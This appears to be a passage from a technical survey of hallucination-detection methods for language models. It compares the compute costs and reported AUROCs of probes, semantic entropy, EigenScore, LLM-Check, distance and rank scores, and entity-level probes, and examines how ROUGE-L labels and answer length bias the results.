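The model already computes the hidden state when it answers, so a linear probe adds only one dot product. For a hidden state with 4,096 components, this takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations per token, so the probe needs less than a millionth of the computing used to process one more token.

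The formula assumes that the model processes the prompt again for each sample. Software can instead process the prompt once and reuse the result, which saves a lot of computing when prompts are long and answers are short. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 20. A single answer takes 220 tokens. Adding ten samples raises the total to 2,420 tokens, or 11 times as many, if the model repeats the prompt each time, but only to 420, or 1.9 times as many, if the samples share it. With 2,000-token answers, sharing the prompt only reduces the total from 11 to 10 times that of a single answer.

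Sampling also doesn't have to increase the delay as much as it increases the computation. A model must generate the tokens of one answer in order, but it can generate several answers in parallel. Ten parallel samples may take only a little longer than one if the server has spare capacity, but on a busy server they use capacity that other queries need.

### Measured times

Phillips and colleagues give cost formulas but no measured times. *OpenHalDet* reports times for its methods with Llama 3.2 3B on a single H800 graphics processor, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. It divides the cost into preparing the inputs, training the detector and scoring answers. It reports the total time, the time for the detector's own run (which includes any training as well as scoring) and the time for final scoring. The total and the detector's run time are identical for every method except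 MIND, so for the others we can't separate training from preparation.

| Method | Total for up to 100 examples (seconds) | Final scoring per example (milliseconds) | Extra tokens generated per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0.76 | 0 |
| MIND | 84.3 | 4.38 | 0 |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 0.20 | 68 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 435.3 | 0.03 | 224 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 74.02 | 224 |

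Semantic entropy took 96 times as long as SAPLMA, but this ratio exaggerates the difference a user would see because SAPLMA's total must leave out the time to generate the original answers. The sampling methods took about 435 seconds to generate up to 500 extra answers, or 0.87 seconds each. At that speed, 100 original answers would take 87 seconds. Adding this to both totals gives 531 seconds for semantic entropy and 92 for SAPLMA, a ratio of 5.8, which is about what we would expect from generating six answers instead of one.

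MIND's total is probably high for the same reason. Training and scoring took only 0.5 of its 84.3 seconds, and the rest is close to the time needed to generate each answer once. A system that saved the hidden states while answering would avoid most of this time.

Generating answers takes almost all of the time needed to compute semantic entropy. Grouping them by meaning added about 8.5 seconds, or 2%, to the total. Grouping would take a larger share with more samples, since the number of possible comparisons rises with the square of the number of samples, *S*, but a faster entailment model would save little time at five samples.

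SAR, another sampling method, needs the same five extra answers as semantic entropy, so its total of 5.1 seconds must leave out the time to generate them.

In the cost tests, SAR has an AUROC of 0.85 and SAPLMA only 0.58. These tests used 100 examples per dataset and kept a fifth of them for testing, so each figure is based on about 20 answers per dataset, and the main results are a much better guide to accuracy.

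### When the training labels pay for themselves

A probe moves most of the computation from live queries to training. Phillips and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions, or 128,000 in total. A system that samples ten extra answers per query would generate that many after 12,800 queries. Beyond that point, a semantic entropy probe (SEP) trained this way uses less total computation than sampling, if the answers have similar lengths.

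More generally, if training uses *M* questions with *S*ₜ samples each, and the alternative is to draw *S* samples per live query, the break-even number of queries is

$$N=\frac{M\,S_t}{S}.$$

A service with 1,000 queries a day would reach 12,800 queries in about 13 days, while one with 50 a day would need more than eight months. Kossen and colleagues used smaller training sets, with ten samples for each of 2,000 questions. It would take 2,000 queries to save as much computing as building one of these sets used.

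Correctness probes usually need fewer generated answers. Generating one answer to each of 4,000 questions and grading it with another language model takes about 8,000 model calls, the same number as sampling on 800 live queries. This count excludes the work of finding reference answers, which could easily cost more than the computation.

Frequent model updates reduce the computing a probe saves. Changing the weights changes the hidden states, so an old probe may stop working, and entropy labels from the old model may no longer describe the new one. Suppose a developer updates a model monthly and retrains the SEP each time on 128,000 sampled answers. At 1,000 queries a day, sampling would need 300,000 answers a month, so the probe still saves more than half. At 100 queries a day, sampling would need only 30,000, and retraining would need about four times as many. It would make sense to test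 the old probe on some graded answers from the new model before retraining, since a small update might not affect it much.

A probe can reduce delays even when it doesn't save computation overall. Developers can generate its training answers in large batches when servers are idle, whereas live sampling uses servers that are also needed for users' queries.

Some developers already have the samples they need, because reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO often generate several answers, called rollouts, to each training prompt. Phillips and colleagues point out that if these were reused, their method would need little extra computing, even for very large models. An SEP should also need little extra computing, apart from the entailment checks. If training also grades the rollouts, the grades can serve as labels for a correctness probe.

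However, the weights change during reinforcement learning, so early rollouts may vary more or less than the finished model's answers. Rollouts from the end of training would be the most useful. Developers would also need to run the finished model once on each prompt to collect its hidden states. The training prompts may differ from users' questions.

### Cheaper alternatives to a probe

Sampling can work with fewer than ten answers. The Bayesian estimator of Ciosek and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.75 with two, although on different models and datasets from those used to test the probes. A service that can generate two extra answers per query might get similar accuracy without training a new probe after each model update.

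A system could also use a probe to decide when to sample. If it drew ten samples only for the 20% of queries where the probe's score was least decisive, it would average two samples per query. This would help with borderline cases, but not with errors that the probe scores as clearly safe.

Using the token probabilities of a single answer takes even less computing. In *OpenHalDet*, perplexity, which is calculated from these probabilities, averaged 0.68, slightly higher than any sampling method and 0.07 below the best trained probes. It needs no correctness labels, except perhaps to choose a threshold, and the model already calculates the probabilities while answering. Perplexity should therefore be the minimum standard for a probe. The logistic regression labelled "SEP" in the benchmark, which is really a correctness probe, only matched it.

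Perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, so one very uncertain token can have little effect on the score for a long answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a score that gives such tokens more weight. At each step, they calculate the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. They then combine the mean and the maximum of these entropies:

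$$\text{CES}=\sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here *h̄* and *h*_max are the mean and maximum token entropy in the answer. *F̂*₀(*h*) is the share of tokens with entropy at most *h* in a reference set of correct answers. Suppose an answer has a mean entropy of 0.55 and a maximum of 1.8. If 80% of the reference tokens have entropies up to 0.55 and 97% up to 1.8, the score is √(0.80 × 0.97), or about 0.88.

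Villani and colleagues tested this Calibrated Entropy Score on ten models and eight question-answering datasets. They report that it was statistically indistinguishable from methods that need several samples, and better than the other single-pass scores that use only the model's outputs. There could still be a small loss in accuracy, but this is a strong result for a method that needs no hidden states and generates only one answer. The reference set normally requires graded answers, but they suggest using all the answers instead if errors are rare.

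Part of the signal may come from the answer's length. Villani and colleagues note that length itself correlates with errors, and a longer answer has more chances to include a high-entropy token. If the tokens' entropies were independent draws from the reference distribution, as the paper's theory assumes, *F̂*₀(*h*_max) would average about *m*/(*m* + 1) for an answer with *m* tokens. That is 0.83 for five tokens and 0.98 for fifty, even when both answers are right.

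Probes could benefit from length in a similar way, since a hidden state at the end of an answer may reflect the answer's length, and one at the end of the prompt may help to predict it. Neither Phillips and colleagues nor *OpenHalDet* includes answer length as a baseline. Length is trivial to measure, and comparing it with a probe would show how much of the probe's accuracy a token count could provide.

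## Scores computed from the shape of hidden states without training

Answer length is one of the simplest uncertainty scores that needs no training. Several more complex scores treat the hidden states as points in space and apply a fixed formula to them. Depending on the score, the formula measures how widely the points spread, how far they lie from reference points, or how much they move between layers. If the points form a different shape when the model is uncertain, a formula could estimate uncertainty without the labels that a probe learns from. Papers often call such scores "training-free", but many need a reference set or a well-chosen layer, and all need a threshold before they can be used to flag an answer.

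### Eigenvalues and the log-determinant

A covariance matrix summarises how a set of vectors varies. Its diagonal holds the variance of each component. The other entries hold the covariances, which are positive when two components tend to rise together. Suppose the vectors have two components, each with a variance of 1. If the components are unrelated, the points form a round cloud. If their covariance is 0.9, the points lie close to a diagonal line. The two matrices are

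$$\Sigma_{\text{round}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{\text{thin}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along the cloud's own axes, starting with its widest direction. The round cloud has eigenvalues 1 and 1, while the thin cloud has 1.9 along the line and 0.1 across it. Both pairs add up to 2, so the two clouds have the same total spread.

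The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. It is 0 for the round cloud and ln 1.9 + ln 0.1 = −1.66 for the thin one. The log-determinant is therefore higher when the points vary in many directions. It also depends on the size of the cloud, since doubling every distance would add 2.77 to both values. If all the points lay exactly on the line, the smaller eigenvalue would be 0 and the log-determinant would be minus infinity.

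### EigenScore and the spread across sampled answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, apply this idea to several answers to the same question. They sample ten answers and take the hidden state at each answer's last token, from the model's middle layer. If the answers agree, these ten vectors should be similar, and if they disagree, the vectors should point in different directions. The score is

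$$\text{EigenScore}=\frac{1}{K}\log\det\left(Z^\top J Z+\alpha I\right)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i.$$

Here *K* is the number of answers, and the columns of *Z* are their hidden states. *J* subtracts the average of each hidden state's components from each of those components. The λs are the eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets, which has only ten rows and columns, one for each answer instead of one for each component. A high score means that the answers are spread out, which the method treats as a sign of error.

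The term α*I* adds 0.001 to every eigenvalue. Without it, two answers with the same wording would make the determinant zero, because their hidden states would be identical.

In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA 7B was asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups. It answered "the Detroit Red Wings" in every sample, although the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue is 5.24 and the other nine are 0.001. The printed scores match base-10 logarithms, which give a score of (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63. On another question, the model gave the correct answer, "electors", in every sample, and the score was again −2.63. Like semantic entropy, EigenScore therefore can't distinguish a repeated error from a repeated correct answer.

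The examples also show how much the score depends on exact wording. In each one, the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 equals the number of differently worded answers, because an exact repetition adds no new direction. When the model alternated between "substitute" and "a substitute", the second wording raised one eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.176 and the score from about −2.63 to −2.40, although the meaning was the same. Answers with different meanings usually raise the eigenvalues further, but paraphrases also raise the score. This matters for long answers, because ten full sentences rarely match exactly, whereas ten one-word answers often do.

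Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA and OPT models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA 7B, with an answer counted as right if its embedding was close enough to that of the reference answer:

| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
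| Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

EigenScore had a clear lead on CoQA and SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage, but no clear lead on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long. In a separate comparison on CoQA, it scored 0.712 against 0.649 for semantic entropy with the same model, but Chen and colleagues took the semantic entropy figure from another paper.

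EigenScore uses hidden states, but it is not a single-pass score because the model has to generate several answers to each question. Performance kept improving up to about 15 answers. Calculating the score took only 0.06 seconds per question. Unlike semantic entropy, EigenScore doesn't need an entailment model, but that model usually accounts for a small part of the computation when there are few samples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the extra generation as a limitation.

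They also tried to make repeated errors easier to detect. They reasoned that extreme values in the hidden states make a model overconfident, so they clipped each component in the second-to-last layer to its usual range, which excludes the top and bottom 0.2% of values from a store of 3,000 tokens. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.2 points in four tests. The store of past tokens is a kind of reference set, although it needs no graded answers.

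### LLM-Check and the spread within one answer

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, remove the need for extra samples by applying a log-determinant to the tokens of one text. They run the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass and collect every token's hidden state at one layer. If there are *m* tokens and *H* is the matrix with their hidden states as columns, the Hidden Score is

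$$\text{Hidden Score}=\frac{1}{m}\ln\det\left(H^\top H\right)=\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\sigma_i.$$

The σs are the singular values of *H*, and their squares are the eigenvalues of *H*ᵀ*H*. This matrix contains the inner product of every pair of hidden states. It is not strictly a covariance matrix, because no average is subtracted from the hidden states first.

Suppose two tokens have hidden states of length 1. If the hidden states are at right angles, the determinant is 1 and the score is 0. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and the score is −1.66/2 = −0.83. In general, each token contributes the logarithm of the squared distance between its hidden state and the space spanned by the earlier ones, so the score is high when tokens keep adding new directions.

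This also means the prompt can dominate the score. In a prompt of 200 tokens followed by a 20-token answer, 200 of the 220 contributions come from the prompt. Those 200 are the same for every answer to that prompt, because later tokens don't affect the hidden states of earlier ones. Dividing by *m* removes the direct effect of length, but later tokens have more earlier directions to overlap with, so the average can still change as a text grows.

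Sriramanan and colleagues treat a high Hidden Score as a sign of hallucination, but the reason is less clear than for EigenScore. Disagreement between sampled answers, which EigenScore measures, suggests that the model is uncertain, but variety among the tokens of a single answer could equally come from a detailed and correct explanation. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that a model that has learned a fact should react differently to a false version of it. That would explain why the hidden states differ, but not why those for the false version should be more spread out.

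Their main test used passages in which people had marked hallucinations, with equal numbers of passages with and without them. With Llama 2 7B, the AUROCs were:

| Score | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | Attention weights in one pass | 0.723 |
| INSIDE | Hidden states of several sampled responses | 0.590 |
| Hidden Score | Hidden states in one pass | 0.584 |
| Windowed entropy | The most uncertain stretch of tokens | 0.569 |
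| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.532 |

The reported percentages imply 167 passages of each kind, so the Hidden Score's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. The score is probably better than chance, but it isn't clearly better than windowed entropy. INSIDE was also at a disadvantage because GPT-3 wrote the sampled responses, while the hidden states came from Llama 2 reading them.

The Attention Score did best in LLM-Check. When a model processes a token, it assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, which control how much information it takes from each. The Attention Score averages, over all tokens, the logarithm of the weight the model assigns to the token it is processing. This does not use the spread of hidden states, so LLM-Check's best result is weak support for measuring their shape.

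The Hidden Score detected some kinds of error much better than others. Its AUROC was 0.81 for passages with invented content, 0.68 for those with wrong entities, such as a wrong name, and 0.59 for those with wrong relations between entities. The test for invented content had only 120 passages. On another set, where GPT-3 had inserted errors into correct texts, the Hidden Score fell to 0.51, which is close to chance, while windowed entropy reached 0.77. Because its performance depends so much on the source of the errors, the Hidden Score would need testing on each new task.

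LLM-Check also requires choosing a layer. In the main test with Llama 2 7B, the Hidden Score came from layer 20 and the Attention Score from layer 21. With Llama 3 8B, they came from layers 15 and 23, respectively. Sriramanan and colleagues say the Attention Score can vary a lot between layers, while the Hidden Score is more stable. They probably chose the layers by comparing results on the test passages, in which case the AUROCs are somewhat too high.

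Computing the Hidden Score for all 32 layers took an average of 2.7 seconds per passage, compared with 98 seconds for INSIDE. Ordinary classifiers that the researchers trained on the same hidden states reached AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.57. However, they were trained on few passages and tested on about 100, so these results are weak evidence of how a well-trained probe would compare.

### Distance from familiar hidden states

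Another approach measures whether a hidden state is unusual compared with a reference set. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$D^2=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Here *h* is the new hidden state, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference set. In the thin cloud, a point one unit from the centre has a squared distance of 1/1.9 = 0.53 if it lies along the line and 1/0.1 = 10 if it lies at right angles to it, because the reference points hardly vary in that second direction. If the reference hidden states follow a bell-shaped distribution, a larger *D*² means a lower density, so people also call this a density score.

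The formula has no trained weights, but it needs a large reference set. For hidden states with 4,096 components, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 4,096 or fewer reference vectors, the matrix has no inverse, so the calculation needs a correction or compressed vectors. The user must also choose a layer and decide whether the reference set should contain only correct answers, which would require grading the answers.

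Local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions the hidden states near a given answer vary in, has a similar requirement. Sriramanan and colleagues note that it needs about 200 neighbouring samples.

If nobody has graded the reference answers, some of them will be wrong. These errors do limited harm to a score based on a single number per token. Villani and colleagues, whose Calibrated Entropy Score compares token entropies with a reference set, assume that a fraction γ of wrong answers shifts the reference distribution by at most γ at any point. With 10% wrong answers, an entropy that belongs at the 80th percentile would appear between the 70th and the 90th, apart from sampling error. However, a single extreme vector can change a covariance matrix by any amount.

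Distance also measures unfamiliarity rather than error. A common misconception could produce a hidden state close to the centre of the reference set, while a correct answer about an obscure chemical might produce one far from it.

### Change across layers and effective rank

A score can also measure how much one token's hidden state changes from layer to layer. A simple version takes the cosine between the token's hidden states at each pair of neighbouring layers, subtracts it from 1 and averages the results. If a hidden state moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the change is 0.4. This needs no reference set, but someone must choose the layers and find out whether large or small changes indicate errors. Srey and colleagues fed measures of variation across layers to a trained probe, which learned from graded answers how to weight them and whether high or low values indicate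 errors.

Effective rank measures the number of directions in which a set of hidden states varies. It divides each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares *p*ₖ, and then takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\text{eRank}=\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\right)$$

Eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2, while eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1 give 1.22. Unlike the log-determinant, effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it.

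*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a critical study of how researchers test such scores, includes effective rank as a new score. It applies the formula to the final layer and treats a low value as a sign of hallucination, because the model may not be using part of its context. In the two-dimensional example, this rule would flag the thin cloud rather than the round one. LLM-Check's rule does the opposite, so at least one of the two explanations must be incomplete.

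The table summarises what each method needs:

| Score | Answers per question | Reference data | Layer | Value treated as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Several, usually ten | Stored tokens for clipping | Middle | High |
| Hidden Score | One | None | Differs by model | High |
| Mahalanobis distance | One | Many hidden states | One or more to choose | High |
| Change across layers | One | None | A range to choose | Must be tested |
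| Effective rank | One | None | Final | Low, in theory |

All five scores also need a threshold, which AUROC doesn't evaluate. In their examples, Chen and colleagues used an EigenScore threshold of −1.74, chosen to balance errors caught against false alarms. Finding one requires graded answers from the same model on a similar task.

### How word-overlap labels reward long answers

Many studies of these scores have used ROUGE-L to decide which answers are wrong. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, allowing gaps. It then takes the harmonic mean of two fractions, the fraction of the model's words that are in this sequence and the fraction of the reference's words that are. An answer that scores below a fixed threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, counts as wrong.

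This penalises long answers. If the reference is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it, the ROUGE-L score is

$$\frac{2\times\frac{1}{n}\times 1}{\frac{1}{n}+1}=\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

At a threshold of 0.3, every correct answer of six or more words counts as wrong if the reference is a single word. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model's twelve-word answer, which included the date, scores only 2/13, or 0.15. The wrong answer "23 episodes" counts as right because it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

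These errors are common when models don't keep their answers short. In the study, Mistral 7B answered Natural Questions when prompted to do so "as briefly as possible", with no examples. ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of the answers as right, while GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, marked 39.0%. Giving Mistral five short example answers narrowed the gap to 20.9% against 35.8%.

If long answers automatically count as wrong, any score that rises with length will seem to detect errors. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 for Mistral 7B, and effective rank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy had weaker correlations of 0.44 and 0.63. EigenScore probably rises with length because it is sensitive to wording, and longer answers have more ways to differ. Effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens it covers, which would also link it to length.

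Chen and colleagues' results may include this effect. EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA rose from 0.764 to 0.808 and then 0.835 as they raised the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.7, and they concluded that detection works better under a stricter test of correctness. But when the reference is one word, only one-word answers can pass at 0.7, while answers of up to five words can pass at 0.3, so a stricter threshold also makes length a better predictor of the label. EigenScore improved more than the other methods they compared, as we might expect if length contributed. It also led when they judged correctness by embedding similarity, so ROUGE-L can't account for its whole lead, although extra words can lower that similarity too.

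### Re-tests with a language model as judge

*The Illusion of Progress* tested the scores on about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, using both kinds of label. The table gives AUROCs for prompts without examples, averaged over the three datasets. "LogDet" is the study's name for LLM-Check's hidden-state measure.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge |
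|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |
| Length of one answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

EigenScore seems to beat semantic entropy for both models with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy leads by 6 to 7 points with the judge's labels. The length of a single answer beats both scores computed from the hidden states of one answer, and the mean length of ten answers is within about a point of EigenScore.

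The study also reports drops that sound larger, such as 30.4% for EigenScore with Mistral on Natural Questions. The AUROC there fell from 0.873 to 0.669, which is 20 points, or 23% of the original figure. The study gets 30.4% by dividing by the lower figure. A fall of 20 points is still large enough to change which method looks best.

Adding example answers to the prompt improved most of the scores. LogDet rose to 0.648 for Llama and 0.641 for Mistral, and effective rank rose to 0.678 and 0.697. The length of a single answer scored 0.671 and 0.693, so LogDet was still worse than length, and effective rank was better by less than 0.01. EigenScore was clearly better than single-answer length for Llama, at 0.746, but the standard deviation of the sampled answers' lengths did about as well (0.751) and takes almost no extra computation once the answers have been sampled.

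These comparisons depend on the judge being more accurate than ROUGE-L. To check this, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers, and their reported agreement was much higher with the judge (0.72) than with ROUGE-L (0.14). However, the researchers deliberately chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures don't describe typical answers. The sample must also have included some answers on which the methods agreed, although an appendix suggests otherwise, because both methods have a recall of 0.957. If two yes-or-no labels always disagreed, their recalls would add up to 1. The basic problem with ROUGE-L follows from its formula, so it doesn't depend on this check.

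None of the study's AUROCs is below 0.5, even for scores close to chance, so the study may have used the test labels to choose whether high or low values mean "wrong". The effective rank results make this seem more likely. The study says low effective rank should indicate hallucination, but effective rank rose with length, and wrong answers tended to be longer, so high values probably indicated wrong answers in these tests.

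In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested LLM-Check and INSIDE on models asked to reason step by step before answering. The models usually became more accurate, but their errors became harder to detect. Scores computed from a model's internal state lost more accuracy than scores based on comparing sampled answers, and the more advanced methods lost their usual advantage over perplexity. A formula that works on direct answers may therefore need retesting when the prompt asks for reasoning.

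### Testing whether a score adds anything to length

Wrong answers tended to be longer in these experiments, even with the judge's labels, so length is a real signal. But a complicated score may add little to it. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers, of which 20 are wrong, and 100 long answers, of which 60 are wrong. A score that only distinguishes long from short has an AUROC of 0.71 on all 200 answers, but 0.5 within each group.

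Testing short and long answers separately would show whether a hidden-state score measures anything besides answer length. Seifi and colleagues group their datasets by answer length when they test other training-free methods on models that read images. The highest token entropy in an answer, measured at temperature 1, had an AUROC of 0.75 on short answers and 0.57 on long ones, a difference that an average over both would hide.

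Another test is to fit a logistic regression that predicts whether graded answers are correct from their length alone, then add the hidden-state score as a second input. If the AUROC on new answers doesn't rise, the score adds nothing useful beyond length for that task. This takes a few hundred graded answers, which would also be enough to train a simple correctness probe for comparison.

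## Long answers, reasoning and code

Most of the scores described so far assign a single number to a whole answer. This works for a trivia answer that makes one claim, but a page about a scientist's life might make fifty claims, most of them right and a few wrong. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, 64% of such pages contain at least one error. Flagging the whole page would not show the reader which claims to check.

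Comparing sampled answers is also harder when they are long. Two biographies entail each other only if they make the same claims, which rarely happens even when both are accurate. Ten sampled biographies of one person would therefore usually form ten groups and get the maximum semantic entropy for ten samples, 2.30. A probe at the last token can miss errors early in a long answer. The model uses that token's hidden state to predict what comes next, so the state may mostly reflect the last sentence and retain little trace of an invented date in the first paragraph.

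### Labelling invented names and dates

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, by scoring every token as the model writes it. An entity has a clear start and end, while a claim can extend over a whole sentence, so a system usually has to wait for the sentence to finish before checking the claim.

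To collect examples, the researchers asked five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for detailed answers about legal cases, medicine, research topics and well-known people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and marked each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinated.

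The researchers checked these labels in two ways. A person who searched for evidence on 50 entities agreed with 84% of Claude's labels. They also inserted 904 errors into 100 passages based on Wikipedia. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

False flags limit how well a detector can score against these labels. Suppose 20% of entities are invented, and Claude flags all of them along with 15.8% of the real ones. About 39% of the "hallucinated" labels are then mistaken, and a detector that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones would have an AUROC of only 0.81. The probes score higher than this on long answers. Perhaps Claude makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers, or more than 20% of entities are invented. The probes may also have learned which real entities Claude has trouble verifying, since obscure facts are hard for a model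 to recall and hard to confirm with a search engine.

### Training a probe to score tokens

The simpler version is a logistic regression on each token's hidden state, taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

Not every token in a false entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie only in the last two digits. The training loss therefore has one part for tokens and one for whole entities:

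$$L=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \ell\Big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\Big)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probe's output for token *i*, *s* is an entity, and *y* is 1 for a hallucinated entity or token and 0 otherwise. The penalty ℓ is −ln *p* when *y* is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) when *y* is 0. The weight *w*ᵢ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe is fitted to every token at first and only to the highest-scoring token in each entity by the end.

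Suppose an invented entity has four tokens with outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token penalties add up to 6.3 before weighting, but the entity penalty is only 0.1 because one high score is enough to flag the entity.

Another version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. The adapters change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, but unlike a linear probe, they can also change what the model writes. With a penalty for changes in the next-token probabilities, Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour stayed almost the same, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 on long answers.

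For the two Llama models in the table, the researchers trained the probes on about 25,000 labelled answers from all five models. LongFact contains requests for long factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions that were not in the probes' training data.

| Test set | Model | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
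| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

### The information each method had

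The probes' large lead on long answers comes from an unequal comparison. To calculate semantic entropy, the researchers cut the text off just before each entity, sampled ten short continuations and grouped them by meaning, so the score could not depend on the entity the model wrote. If the text stops at "She later moved to", the model could sensibly continue with a city, a country or a new employer, and the entropy can be high even if the model would get all three right. The probes, by contrast, used the entity itself and were trained on thousands of labelled answers.

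A fairer test of sampling would be to turn each entity into a question, such as "Which city did she move to in 1954?", and compare several of the model's answers.

Perplexity is a better baseline here because it uses the probabilities of the entity's own tokens. On LongFact, its AUROC was 0.76 for the 8B model and 0.71 for the 70B model, so the linear probe led by 9 and 16 points. Some of this lead may come from training on labels rather than from the hidden states. Training a classifier on token probabilities with the same labels would separate the two effects.

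The linear probe's advantage was less consistent on short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.938 and the probe scored 0.918. This test was unusually easy because it included only questions that the model answered correctly in all five samples or in none.

On MATH, a probe's score for a solution is the highest score of any token in it. The linear probe and semantic entropy performed almost equally well for the 8B model, although the researchers had not trained the probe on mathematics. However, the highest token score tends to rise with the length of the solution, and the paper has no length baseline.

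Probes trained only on short answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. A developer who trains on trivia to avoid the expensive web-search labels therefore loses a lot of accuracy on long text.

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a probe on one model could find errors in text that another model had written. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. Since the first model didn't generate the other model's text, these probes seem to detect whether an entity is familiar or plausible to the model reading it, not just how uncertain the model that wrote the text was.

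At a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B catches 65% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact, and the version with adapters catches 72%. In an answer with 40 entities, 8 of them invented, the linear probe would flag about 5 of the invented ones and 3 of the real ones. These flags could help a person decide what to check first, but the probe would still miss about 3 of the 8 errors. The method also isn't designed to detect false relationships between real entities, such as a scientist credited with a prize she never won.

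More complicated probes might do better. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks beat linear probes at scoring tokens, but Srey and colleagues found that neural networks brought only limited gains in scoring whole answers.

### How written reasoning weakens the signal

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, so the final answer depends heavily on the text just before it. If the working ends with "so the total is 42", the model will almost certainly write 42 as its answer. The probability of that token then measures whether the answer matches the working, so it can be high even when the working is wrong.

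Cheng and colleagues measured this effect on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy from 55% to 77%. The entropy over the answer options fell by 87%, and the AUROC of the option probabilities fell from 0.72 to 0.64. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 81% to 92% and the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The models became much more confident, but their confidence was less useful for finding the remaining errors.

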